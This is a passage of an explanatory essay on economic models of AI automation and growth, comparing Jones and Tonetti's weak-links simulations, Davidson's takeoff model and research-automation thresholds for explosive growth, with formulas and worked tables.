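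Jones and Liu's estimates for American manufacturing also suggest that machines have become little better at individual tasks since 1960. This is hard to reconcile with Jones and Tonetti's machine advantage of at least 3.6 percentage points a year. Their different methods may explain part of the conflict, because Jones and Liu attribute all productivity growth to automation and better machines, while Jones and Tonetti allow for other sources.

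The two effects on the capital share need not cancel out. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, builds on Jones and Liu's approach and makes data the driver of automation. In that model, machines take over tasks faster than falling costs reduce spending on the automated tasks, so the capital share approaches 100 percent even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

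### Ideas, machines and output in one loop

Jones and Tonetti's model of the future lets the pace of automation change. New ideas make machines more productive, and better machines take over more tasks. The extra output then pays for more machines and more research, which produces more ideas. Using A for the stock of ideas and R for spending on research, the equation for new ideas is

dA/dt = q × R × Aᵠ,

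where q is a constant. Doubling research spending doubles the number of new ideas. Jones and Tonetti set φ at −2, following earlier estimates of how quickly ideas become harder to find.

Research in this model uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, so automating the production of goods automates research to the same extent. In the model, society spends a fixed share of output on research and invests 20 percent of output, and population grows by 1 percent a year.

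In the model, a 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas makes people 0.5 percent more productive (the human exponent) and machines 4.13 percent more productive (the machine exponent). The stock of ideas initially grows by 1 percent a year, so these are also the initial annual productivity gains. Machines do some tasks better than others, and firms automate tasks in order from easiest to hardest for machines.

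This describes the calibration (the choice of parameters to match data) in which AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950. A second calibration assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the machine advantage is 9.5 points a year instead of 3.6. That gives a machine exponent of 9.96.

### Total returns to scale

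The strength of the whole loop depends on how much extra output a given increase in output eventually produces. Jones and Tonetti derive a formula for these total returns to scale, which applies when people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it:

Total returns = 1/(1 − φ) × (human exponent + machine exponent × k/(1 − k))

Here k is the capital share, which settles at about 36 percent. With φ at −2, the factor 1/(1 − φ) is one third, so 1 percent more research spending eventually leads to a third of a percent more ideas.

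The term k/(1 − k) adds up a series of effects. If machines become 1 percent better, output rises by 0.36 percent. Part of that output becomes new machines, so the stock of machines also grows by 0.36 percent and raises output by another 0.13 percent, and so on. The total is 0.57 percent. The two calibrations therefore give:

- Private business: 1/3 × (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57) = 0.95
- Computer industry: 1/3 × (0.5 + 9.96 × 0.57) = 2.06

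Below one, each round of the loop is weaker than the round before, and the economy approaches a constant growth rate:

Long-run growth per person = total returns × population growth / (1 − total returns)

In the private-business calibration, 1 percent more people first raises income per person by 0.95 percent. The extra income pays for more research and machines, which raise income again, and each round of gains is 95 percent as large as the one before. Together the rounds add up to 19 percent. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, income per person would therefore eventually grow by 19 percent a year, more than nine times the industrial-era rate. In the computer calibration, each round is about twice as large as the one before, so growth is explosive even without a growing population.

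### Why a φ of −2 does not bring a slowdown

With a constant research workforce and φ at −2, growth falls from 2 to 1 percent within 17 years. That calculation includes only the direct effect of ideas on later discoveries, which φ measures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a general way to add up several effects. It calculates how much a 1 percent increase in technology raises the flow of new technology through all of them together, with outside inputs such as population held constant. Growth keeps accelerating on its own when this total effect is above 1 percent.

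In Jones and Tonetti's model, having 1 percent more ideas directly reduces new discoveries by 2 percent. But those ideas also eventually raise output by 2.86 percent in the private-business calibration, and research spending rises in proportion. On net, new discoveries increase by 0.86 percent, so the economy behaves roughly as if the exponent φ were 0.86. The same calculation for the computer calibration gives an exponent of about 4.2.

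Because the exponent of 0.86 is below 1, growth in the private-business calibration would eventually fade, though very slowly, if population were constant. If population instead grows 1 percent a year, the loop amplifies its effect, and economic growth settles at a long-run rate of 19 percent.

Automation is essential here because it maintains the capital share. If machines stopped taking over tasks, that share would fall towards zero, as it did in Jones and Tonetti's model when they froze automation in 1950, and better machines would hardly matter. With only the human exponent left in the formula, total returns would drop to 0.17 and long-run growth to 0.2 percent a year, a tenth of the industrial-era rate.

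The loop also explains why any acceleration is slow. With φ at −2, ideas can grow by 1 percent a year only if research spending grows by 3 percent a year. Total output also grows by 3 percent a year at the start of the private-business simulation, with 2 percent from income per person and 1 percent from population. If spending growth rose to 3.9 percent, the growth rate of ideas would increase only from 1 percent to 1.01 percent within a year.

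### Three endings

Data on past automation provide little evidence about the last few tasks that people will do, so Jones and Tonetti run each calibration with three assumptions about them. In the first, machines eventually become cheaper than people at every task. In the second, people's share of tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero. In the third, people permanently keep 3 percent of tasks.

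| Fate of human tasks | Capital share in the long run | Growth if machines improve as in private business | Growth if machines improve as in computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take over every task | 100% | Explosive | Explosive |
| Human share shrinks towards zero | About 36% | Approaches 19% a year | Explosive |
| 3 percent stay human | 0% | Rises for decades, then falls towards 0.5% | Rises much faster, then falls towards 0.5% |

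Even as people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero, they receive about 64 percent of income, because the tasks they keep are the weak links and spending shifts towards whatever is scarce. Workers concentrate in fewer and fewer tasks, each of which becomes more valuable.

In the private-business calibration, the three paths look the same for about 75 years, so no one could tell from growth statistics during that time which outcome would follow. Growth starts at 2 percent a year and reaches only about 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant 2 percent growth.

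Permanently leaving 3 percent of tasks to people has almost no effect until the human share gets close to that limit. People did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. If machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, the human share takes about 109 years to fall to 3 percent. Automation speeds up in the simulation, so the share reaches the limit somewhat sooner.

Once only the permanent human tasks remain, machines supply everything else in abundance, and growth slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti put this rate at 0.5 percent a year, but their equations imply that growth per person would eventually settle at about 0.2 percent, the same rate as when automation stops. People improve by 0.5 percent a year only while ideas grow by 1 percent, which requires research spending to grow by 3 percent. Spending could not keep growing that fast with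 output growing so slowly.

### If all machines improved like computers

In the computer calibration, growth starts at 4.2 percent a year, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the result means that the growth rate keeps rising until something outside the model stops it.

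Even this explosion takes about 40 years from the simulation's start in 2020. Jones and Tonetti compare it with a simpler economy in which growth depends only on the level of income. With total returns of 2.06, each doubling of income slightly more than doubles the growth rate. If growth starts at 4.2 percent a year, income becomes infinite after 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years. The full model takes longer because machines take time to remove the weak links.

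The world has not followed this path so far. American output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, well below the 4.2 percent at the start of the simulation. A break with the past could still begin after 2020, which would shift the simulation's dates. Recent data are compatible with the private-business path but hardly test it, because the model predicts an acceleration of only a few tenths of a point over decades, and ordinary revisions to the statistics are just as large.

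### Where the slow acceleration comes from

Much of the acceleration in the private-business calibration comes from an assumption about how fast people improve. In Jones and Tonetti's accounts of the past, human improvement and all other progress unrelated to machines add up to −0.1 percent a year. For the future, they assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose "via introspection". If people also improved at that rate in the past, something else must have reduced productivity growth by 0.6 points a year. They suggest a worsening allocation of resources as one possible cause. In the simulation, this drag slowly fades to zero while people continue to improve.

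In the long-run formula, the loop produces growth of 2.9 percent when ideas grow by 1 percent a year. The drag, which is fading, lowers this by 0.9 points, since lost output also means fewer machines. That leaves 1.9 percent, close to the actual starting rate. Removing the drag therefore adds more than the half point by which growth rises before 2075. If the drag continued, growth would not speed up, because research spending would grow by about 2.9 percent a year, slightly less than the 3 percent needed to keep ideas growing at their current rate.

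The computer calibration doesn't have this weakness because its output grows by 5.2 percent a year from the start, including population growth. Research spending therefore grows fast enough for discovery to accelerate even if the drag remains.

Total returns in the private-business calibration are so close to one that small changes to the inputs greatly change the long-run rate. The next table shows the rate recalculated from Jones and Tonetti's formulas, with the capital share kept at 36 percent.

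| Change to the private-business calibration | Total returns | Long-run growth per person (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 19 |
| Population grows by 0.5 percent a year | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| Population is constant | 0.95 | 0 |
| People do not improve at individual tasks | 0.69 | 2.2 |
| σ is 0.2 instead of 0.3 | 0.82 | 4.5 |
| σ is 0.2 and machines take over 2 percent of remaining tasks a year | 1.02 | Explosive |

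If people do not improve at all, as the historical accounts suggest, income would grow only slightly faster than in the industrial era even if automation continued forever. A lower σ also weakens the loop, because the same record of productivity growth then implies that machines improve more slowly. But slightly faster automation would raise total returns above one again.

An apparent error in the March draft shows this sensitivity. The draft lists 3.46 for the parameter that determines the capital share, which would produce a share of 41 percent and total returns of 1.13, high enough for explosive growth. The 3.93 listed for a neighbouring parameter would instead produce the 36 percent share used in the text, which closely matches the simulated share, so the two values were probably swapped.

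The prediction of 19 percent growth is therefore very weak evidence about the far future. The model's predictions for the next few decades are more reliable, because it starts from today's growth rate and a feedback loop with total returns near one changes that rate only gradually.

### How the results have changed since January

The simulations have changed with each revision. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti found that growth would reach at least 5 percent a year in every scenario, with income 19 percent above its old trend by 2060. The March draft has both the 13 percent figure and the separate calibration for computers. In May, Jones presented slightly faster versions of both paths. He also renamed the computer scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the doubling of transistor counts on chips about every two years. Growth in that scenario starts at 4.7 percent instead of 4.2 and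 later reaches 7.3 and then 13 percent.

Bayesian Investor, writing in July, dates the 13 percent to 2040. In the March draft, growth for that year was 9.6 percent. By July the paper also used a σ of 0.2, which alone would slow growth, so Jones and Tonetti must have changed other inputs too. The November version is still subtitled "How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion".

Jones's own summary is more cautious than the 19 percent figure. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his summer article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he writes that growth might exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates almost all the weak links. He expects something between business as usual and a dramatic acceleration. The article notes that Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic since 30 June 2026, and that the company approached him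 after he finished the paper.

Jones has since co-written a study with a much faster scenario. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an "extreme" case in which growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030 and AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. In its modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by then. The study takes the future path of AI's abilities as given and works out the economic effects, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model the pace of automation comes from the slow loop between ideas, machines and output. If machines' abilities jumped suddenly, the three endings would therefore diverge in less than 75 years, since the jump could exhaust the automatable tasks within years and leave only those that need people.

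## When some tasks are never automated: a temporary rise in growth

If people keep doing some essential tasks forever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which they improve at those tasks, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's simulation with 3 percent of tasks never automated. Before then, output can rise substantially, and the economy can grow much faster than 2 percent a year. How much faster depends on the total gain in output and how many years it takes.

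### The gain from unlimited machines

Unlimited machines in a fixed set of tasks would raise the level of output permanently but its growth rate only temporarily. Suppose these machines add 20 percent to output over ten years in an economy that otherwise grows by 2 percent a year. The economy grows by almost 4 percent a year during that decade and by 2 percent afterwards, and it stays 20 percent richer than it would have been.

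Jones and Tonetti calculate the largest such gain that a fixed set of tasks can provide, by supposing that machines do those tasks in unlimited amounts. Let X be the output of the automated tasks and Z the output of all the others. Writing r for (1 − σ)/σ, the standard formula for total output Y is

Y⁻ʳ = u × X⁻ʳ + v × Z⁻ʳ,

where u and v are fixed weights. In a competitive economy, each group's share of income equals its share of the right-hand side. Let s be the income share of the automated tasks (not the saving rate, as in earlier formulas). When σ is below one, r is positive, so X⁻ʳ falls to zero as X becomes unlimited. Only the second term remains, which is 1 − s times the old total. Output therefore rises by a factor of

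(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the factor is 1/(1 − s). Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper on parallel processors. *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies it to professional work, where a job can speed up at most fourfold if a quarter of it cannot go any faster. The factor is smaller for lower values of σ and grows without bound as σ approaches one.

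Jones and Tonetti work through three cases. The first is software, which accounts for about 2 percent of American income. The second is cognitive labour, which earns perhaps a third of that income, or half of everything paid to workers. In the third, machines do 95 percent of all tasks, leaving people with work such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring a renovated building. The table also shows the extra growth if the gain in each case arrives evenly over 10 or 30 years.

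| Tasks made unlimited | σ | Total gain in output | Extra growth over 10 years (points a year) | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of income) | 0.3 | 0.9% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Software (2% of income) | 0.5 | 2% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cognitive labour (one third) | 0.3 | 19% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Cognitive labour (one third) | 0.5 | 50% | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 95% of equally weighted tasks | 0.3 | 3.6 times as much | 14 | 4.4 |
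| 95% of equally weighted tasks | 0.5 | 20 times as much | 35 | 10.5 |

Jones and Tonetti give the third figure as 18 percent, a rounding difference. Conversable Economist reports a 19 percent gain from Jones's summer essay, but that figure is for cognitive labour that makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives 19 percent when σ is 0.2.

Unlimited free software would barely raise measured growth. Replacing all cognitive labour within a decade would nearly double the industrial-era growth rate, even at the lower σ, but only for that decade. A slower transition seems more likely, since Jones notes that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy. Spread over 50 years, the 19 percent gain would add only about a third of a percentage point to annual growth.

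### When displaced workers move

These gains are too low in one respect, because the formula holds the inputs to the remaining tasks fixed. If the cognitive workers replaced by machines take up physical work and do it as well as existing workers, labour in the remaining human tasks doubles. With σ at 0.3, output then rises by 48 percent instead of 19 percent. The extra output also pays for more machines. If society keeps investing the same share of output, the stock of machines eventually grows in proportion to output, and output reaches 2.7 times its original level.

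A second formula covers this longer adjustment. If machines take over tasks that earn a share m of all wages, output eventually rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − m))^(1/(1 − σ)).

Retraining half the workforce and building that many machines would take decades. Even so, a 2.7-fold gain spread over 30 years would add 3.4 percentage points to annual growth, compared with 0.6 points if all workers stayed in their current jobs.

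The case with 95 percent of tasks needs a correction in the other direction, because it assumes that those tasks earn 95 percent of income. By Jones and Tonetti's figures for 2023, people did only 19 percent of tasks but received 58 percent of income. If the last 5 percent of tasks were typical of the ones people do now, they would earn about 15 percent of income. Unlimited output of everything else would then multiply today's output by 2.2 instead of 3.6, because much of the gain from automation has already happened. If workers move and machines keep pace, the second formula gives 6.7.

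### Double-digit growth below full automation

*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, an online summary of a paper written for economists, describes a much larger temporary rise. It accepts that the slowest-improving task determines long-run growth, but argues that partial automation could still cause decades of growth above 10 percent a year.

Several of its reasons to expect incomplete automation have little to do with what machines can do. When the company DoNotPay planned to have a language model feed instructions to a lawyer in court, several state bar associations threatened criminal charges. Governments are unlikely to automate politicians or judges. Customers may also prefer a person. Expensive buildings, for example, still employ doormen long after the invention of automatic doors.

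The simulations modify the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson built in 2023 to study how quickly AI might go from doing some cognitive work to doing all of it. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, one each for goods and services, computer hardware research, and software research. Each combines human labour, physical capital and AI. In the model, companies use more and more computing power to train AI systems, and each increase, adjusted for better software, lets AI do more tasks. AI then speeds up hardware and software research, which makes larger training runs possible. In Davidson's median result, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them in 3.6 years.

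The main modification caps the share of tasks that AI can ever do. Automation proceeds as before until it reaches the cap, then stops permanently.

| Highest share of tasks AI can do | Peak growth of world output (percent a year) | Growth first passes 10 percent | Years above 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85 | 2037 | No end |
| 99% | 81 | 2037 | 63 |
| 95% | 71 | 2037 | 47 |
| 90% | 60 | 2038 | 34 |
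| 80% | 44 | 2038 | 14 |
| 60% | 23 | 2038 | 10 |
| 40% | 12 | 2044 | 5 |
| 20% | 6 | Never | 0 |

These rates are for total world output, which has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900. In his 2021 report, Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year. By that standard, growth in the simulations becomes explosive only if the ceiling is above some value between 60 and 80 percent.

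A second modification sets no permanent limit on automation but makes some tasks much harder to automate. If half of all tasks need training runs up to a billion times larger than the model otherwise assumes, full automation comes 41 years, rather than 5 years, after growth first passes 10 percent. Growth still peaks at 37 percent a year. In some runs of the model, growth peaks before full automation, mainly when the hard tasks are few but very hard.

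Davidson's ceilings are not directly comparable with Jones and Tonetti's percentages. Davidson weights each task by the wages people earned from it in 2020, so automation starts from zero. Jones and Tonetti count every task people have ever had to do, and machines already do 81 percent of those. If people permanently keep 3 percentage points of the 19 percent they still do, machines take over about 84 percent of today's human work. The closest row in the table is the 80 percent ceiling, where growth peaks at 44 percent a year. In Jones and Tonetti's private-business calibration, growth reaches only about 2.5 percent a year by 2075.

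### Why the surge is so large

Much of the difference comes from σ. In Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, cognitive work earns half of world income, and an unlimited supply of it would raise output about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed the same. The formula for one-off gains gives a factor of four when σ is two thirds. At Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, the same unlimited supply would raise output by only 35 percent.

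The annual growth rate from this gain depends on the speed of automation. A fourfold increase over 3.6 years is growth of 47 percent a year, and a 35 percent increase over the same period is about 9 percent a year. Davidson's model also leaves out delays between when AI can do a task affordably and when firms use it for that task. He acknowledges that regulation and resistance from existing businesses could hold back adoption, so the peak rates are best read as estimates of growth with almost no such obstacles.

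Investment keeps the surge going after the initial jump. In the earlier numerical example, a dollar of machines produces 28 cents of output a year, 25 percent of output is saved, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. If abundant cognitive work quadruples output per machine, the stock of machines can grow by 0.25 × 1.12 − 0.05, or 23 percent a year. With σ at 0.3, output per machine rises less, and the stock can grow by only 4.4 percent a year.

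Rapid growth lasts until the tasks left to people limit output. With σ at two thirds, the second formula gives a total gain of 8,000 times if at most 95 percent of tasks can be automated, 125 times if the ceiling is 80 percent and 16 times if it is 60 percent. At 23 percent growth a year, these gains would take about 43, 23 and 13 years. The simulations show growth above 10 percent for 47, 14 and 10 years, so this arithmetic accounts for most of the pattern. A lower σ makes the rise in growth longer but much smaller. With σ at 0.3, a 95 percent ceiling would allow a gain of 72 times, which would take about a century at 4.4 percent a year.

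The fourfold jump and the investment boom also depend on Davidson's model leaving out physical labour. In this simplified model, only cognitive work and physical capital produce goods, and society can always build more capital. If half of all wages paid for physical work that robots could not do, and σ were two thirds, even unlimited cognitive work would eventually raise output only eightfold. Double-digit growth could then last at most about 22 years.

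Other assumptions make the surge too small. In the model, technology outside computing improves at a fixed rate, however much AI is available to do research. Davidson calls the resulting delay in the growth of physical capital unrealistic, because he expects billions of AI systems to design factories that could copy themselves within a year. *GATE* (2025), a later growth model from the research group Epoch AI, lets investment respond to economic conditions and includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly, which would tend to flatten a sudden boom.

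### A few fast decades in a slow era

Whether a temporary surge counts as an acceleration depends on the length of the period being compared. If the 3.6-fold gain from automating 95 percent of tasks arrived over 30 years, on top of 2 percent growth, output per person would grow by 6.5 percent a year during that time, far faster than the leading economies managed in any long stretch of the industrial era. If growth then fell to 0.5 percent, Jones and Tonetti's assumed rate of human improvement, an economy that had continued at 2 percent would catch up 87 years after the surge ended. Over two centuries, growth in the surging economy would average 1.4 percent a year, well below the industrial-era benchmark.

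If people kept getting better at the remaining tasks by 2 percent a year, perhaps with the help of new methods, the same surge would lead to a higher two-century average growth rate of about 2.7 percent. Growth over the very long run therefore depends less on the surge than on what limits growth after it.

A 50-year surge in growth is an acceleration for everyone who lives through it, even if it leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged or lower. If Charles Jones is right that much of American growth since 1950 came from sources that cannot last, the industrial era was itself partly a long temporary rise, and it would be inconsistent to dismiss another surge merely because it ends.

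### Recognising a surge from inside

Growth statistics would be a poor guide to whether the acceleration was permanent. In the modified Davidson model, double-digit growth begins in 2037 or 2038 with any automation ceiling from 60 to 100 percent. Peak growth depends on the ceiling, but nobody could know in advance which peak to expect. Even a faster doubling of output would not show that growth will stay fast. World output doubled in the 26 years to 1962 and again in the 15 years to 1977, but the next doubling took 23 years, according to the historical figures in the *Takeoff speeds report*.

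Capital's share of income would not distinguish a temporary rise in growth from a lasting one early on either, because the share's paths in Jones and Tonetti's simulations look alike until the economy gets close to the limit. In Davidson's model, abundant AI makes physical capital the scarce input, so capital can earn a rising share of income during a surge that later ends.

An earlier sign that the surge was probably nearing its end would be machines taking over fewer and fewer new tasks each year while still improving at the work they already did. The work left to people would also become expensive compared with everything else, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. Kindergartens and live theatre, for example, would take up a growing part of household budgets while manufactured goods became almost free.

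Whether growth could surge again would also depend on why people still did the remaining tasks. A law that reserves work for people becomes more costly to keep as the rest of the economy grows, so governments might repeal it. Customers who value a human performer for being human would have no such reason to switch, however cheap the alternative became.

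## When research is automated before production: the threshold for explosive growth

Machines might take over research well before they can teach kindergarten or rewire a house. The number of human researchers would then no longer limit discovery, and extra output would pay for more research machines. Growth could become explosive while people still did much of the work in production, if output and discovery reinforced each other strongly enough.

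### A loop between machines and ideas

Aghion, Jones and Jones described a simple version of this loop in 2019. Population is constant, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is exactly one in both production and research. At that value, people and machines each keep a constant share of income, however abundant machines become. Two equations describe the economy:

- Output: Y = A × Kᵏ × L¹⁻ᵏ
- New knowledge: dA/dt = c × Kᵇ × Aᵠ

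As before, A is knowledge, K is the stock of machines and φ is the spillover exponent. L is the number of workers, and the constant c includes the number of researchers. The exponent k is capital's share in production, and b is its share in research. Both also measure automation, because when σ is one and tasks are weighted equally, capital's share equals the share of tasks that machines do.

Society invests a constant share of output in new machines, so the stock of machines can keep growing at a rate g only if output does too. Growth in machines contributes k × g to output growth, and growth in knowledge must contribute the remaining (1 − k) × g.

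Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, c × Kᵇ/A¹⁻ᵠ. Each year, the growing stock of machines pushes this rate up by b × g percent, and the growing stock of knowledge pulls it down by (1 − φ) × (1 − k) × g percent. If the push is stronger, discovery speeds up, output and investment follow, and growth explodes. The threshold is

b > (1 − φ) × (1 − k).

Capital's share in research must therefore exceed (1 − φ) times labour's share in production.

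| φ | Research share needed if labour's share in production is 65% | If it is 30% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 1.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| −2 | 1.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

With φ at −2 and labour's share of production at 65 percent, even fully automated research falls short of the threshold. Labour's share would first have to drop below one third, which means that machines would already do most of the work in production. This fits Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one on its own.

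Proving that output becomes infinite in finite time is harder than comparing the two forces. Philip Trammell found and corrected an error in the 2019 paper's proof. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Charles Jones (2026) presents a shorter proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro gave him in December 2025. It tracks A¹⁻ᵠ and K¹⁻ᵏ instead of A and K, the same transformation that earlier turned fading growth into a straight line. If we ignore wear on machines, each transformed stock grows in proportion to a power of the other. The two powers are 1/(1 − φ) and b/(1 − k), and the stocks become infinite in finite time if the product of these powers is above one, which is the same threshold as before. Wear does not change the result, because investment eventually outpaces it.

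Crossing the threshold need not bring an explosion soon. The two equations, again without wear, approach a path on which output becomes infinite after (p + 1)/g years. Here g is the current growth rate of output, and p is (2 − φ) divided by the amount by which b exceeds the threshold. With φ at 0.5, labour's share at 65 percent and growth of 2 percent a year, the wait is about 1,050 years if machines do 40 percent of research, 480 years if they do half and 160 years if they do all of it. Growth doubles once half of the wait has passed. A sudden switch to machines in research would also raise growth immediately. If growth jumped to 10 percent, the wait with fully automated research would be 32 years.

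### The same threshold from a model of tasks

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study the approach to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing power grows, machines take over harder tasks in both production and research, though research may contain more of the hardest ones.

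Korinek and Suh state in Proposition 11 that growth becomes explosive once the automated share of research tasks exceeds (1 − φ) times the share of production tasks left to people. This is the inequality above, with shares of tasks in place of shares of income. They also assume that σ is one, that machines never wear out, and that society saves a constant share of output and divides its capital between production and research in fixed proportions.

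In this model, if machines do at least some of the research, automating enough of production always leads to explosive growth. If they do 30 percent of research tasks and φ is −2, growth becomes explosive only when people's share of production tasks falls below 10 percent. Wages then rise without limit along with output, because better technology makes the remaining workers more productive.

Korinek and Suh expect that resources in fixed supply, such as minerals and energy, will eventually limit both output and ideas. In a separate version of their model without technical progress, a resource that earns 10 percent of income is enough to end growth. With progress and σ at one, such a resource only raises the threshold for explosive growth, because its share of income is added to labour's. If the resource earned 10 percent of income and labour earned nothing, capital would need a 30 percent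 share in research when φ is −2. A resource that machines and knowledge could not easily replace would limit growth much more.

### How weak links undermine the threshold

The derivation requires σ = 1, the only case in which each doubling of research machines speeds up discovery by the same percentage. If σ is below 1 and the set of automated tasks is fixed, b and k both fall towards zero as machines become abundant. The threshold rises towards 1 − φ as b falls, so growth can speed up for a while but cannot explode for any φ below 1.

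In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) shows how strong this effect could be in research. His model divides research into tasks that people or machines can do and calculates how much faster discovery becomes for each dollar spent. His main example uses a σ of 0.5 across tasks. About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour, including buildings and materials. In the model, capital's share of spending equals the percentage by which discovery speeds up when machines become 1 percent better, so it corresponds to b.

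A value of one third would put today's economy almost exactly at the threshold if φ were 0.5 and σ were one. Growth would then have been steady if the number of researchers had stayed constant, and should have accelerated as that number multiplied. It did not accelerate, which suggests that φ or σ is lower.

Even infinitely good machines speed up discovery by a factor of only 2.25 (1 divided by the square of two thirds) if they just do the research tasks that machines do now. If AI can do only half of those tasks, and the rest depend on equipment such as telescopes and particle accelerators, the factor is 1.44. Discovery speeds up much more when machines take over tasks from people, as the next table shows for a case in which machines start with half of all research tasks.

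| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Productivity of machines | Speed of discovery (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | 2.25 |
| 25% | Unlimited | 4 |
| 80% | Ten times today's | About 10 |
| 90% | Unlimited | 225 |
| All | Unchanged | 2.25 |

A tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI takes over about half of the research tasks that people do, however good it is at the tasks it has already taken over. Benjamin Jones gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, which radically changed one step in drug design without speeding up the whole process very much. He expects that AI could enormously speed up discovery in mathematics or software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking. Slower fields would then hold back the wider economy, a problem he calls a double bottleneck.

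Research could become ten times faster without crossing the threshold for explosive growth. If AI takes over 80 percent of people's tasks and machines become ten times as productive, his formulas imply that capital's share of research spending rises from 33 to about 59 percent. That would be enough for explosive growth if φ were 0.5, but not if φ were 0. If machines then became another ten times as productive, the share would fall to 31 percent, which is too low even if φ were 0.5.

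Below the threshold, even a tenfold speed-up is temporary, like the effect of any other single wave of automation. If knowledge growth jumps from 2 to 20 percent a year and research inputs then stay constant, growth takes 90 years to return to 2 percent when φ is 0.5, and knowledge increases a hundredfold in that time. When φ is −2, the return takes only 15 years, and knowledge little more than doubles.

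### Fully automated research in Growiec's framework

Growiec finds that fully automating research produces the same growth rate as full automation, even if production still needs people. This holds only if knowledge grows faster than the stock of machines, as it does in his earlier model when spillovers are positive.

The equations of his later model, in which knowledge improves only software, imply a smaller gain. Once programs supply all the instructions in research, laboratory machines limit discovery, and growth stays below the full-automation rate. These machines also limit discovery under partial automation when φ is above 1.

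Automating research still makes a large difference in the later model. It lowers the φ needed for constant growth from 1 to 0, so growth would no longer fade at a φ of 0.5. In the earlier numerical example, where hardware starts at 35 percent of research income, long-run growth would be about 3.9 percent a year, nearly twice the industrial-era rate but far below the 15 percent that full automation would bring. If research machines also became ten times as productive, growth would reach about 10 percent. With φ below 0, growth would fade even if research needed no people.

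### A lower threshold from chips and software

The models so far treat knowledge as a single stock, but AI depends on technologies that improve at very different rates. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models several research sectors that help one another. For example, better chips can run more AI workers, and those workers can improve both algorithms and the next chips. Higher output also pays for more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

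In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the results, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that growth would become explosive once AI did just 13 percent of the tasks people now do in each sector, including research. At 8 percent, the long-run growth rate would double.

A simplified calculation shows how the threshold can be so low. The size of the AI workforce depends on the number of chips, their quality and the quality of the algorithms. As round figures for illustration, let 1 percent more research effort eventually improve chips by 5 percent, algorithms by 1.5 percent and production technology by a third of a percent. AI does a share f of the human tasks in every sector, and σ is one. An AI workforce that is 1 percent larger then has three effects on its own later size:

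- Better chips add 5f percent.
- Better algorithms add 1.5f percent.
- Higher output, after investment has responded, pays for about 1.5f percent more chips.

Together they add 8f percent. The loop amplifies itself if this is more than the original 1 percent, which happens when f is above 12.5 percent.

Chip research contributes most because diminishing returns have historically been much weaker there than in other sectors. With the round figures, automating a task in chip research strengthens the loop five times as much as automating one in goods production. In the full calibration by Davidson and colleagues, the ratio is about ten.

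They also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. Output becomes infinite within six years. In the simplified calculation, software research alone would add 1.5 percent to the AI workforce for each initial 1 percent increase, which is enough to cause an explosion. But if 1 percent more research improved algorithms by less than 1 percent, automating software research could not cause an explosion by itself.

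If AI took over the threshold 13 percent of today's human tasks, weighted by wages, and σ were one, payments to AI would equal 13 percent of what workers earn now, or about 8 percent of total income. That is well over twice the roughly 3 percent that Jones and Tonetti find American private business pays for all information technology. The information technology share is also falling, which is hard to reconcile with a σ of one.

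Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their 13 percent threshold ignores bottlenecks, which would make growth trail off. They show that growth can still explode if machines take over new tasks fast enough to offset them. With bottlenecks, the speed of automation matters more than the share of tasks automated at any one time. They add that output could take many decades to become infinite in an economy only slightly above the threshold.

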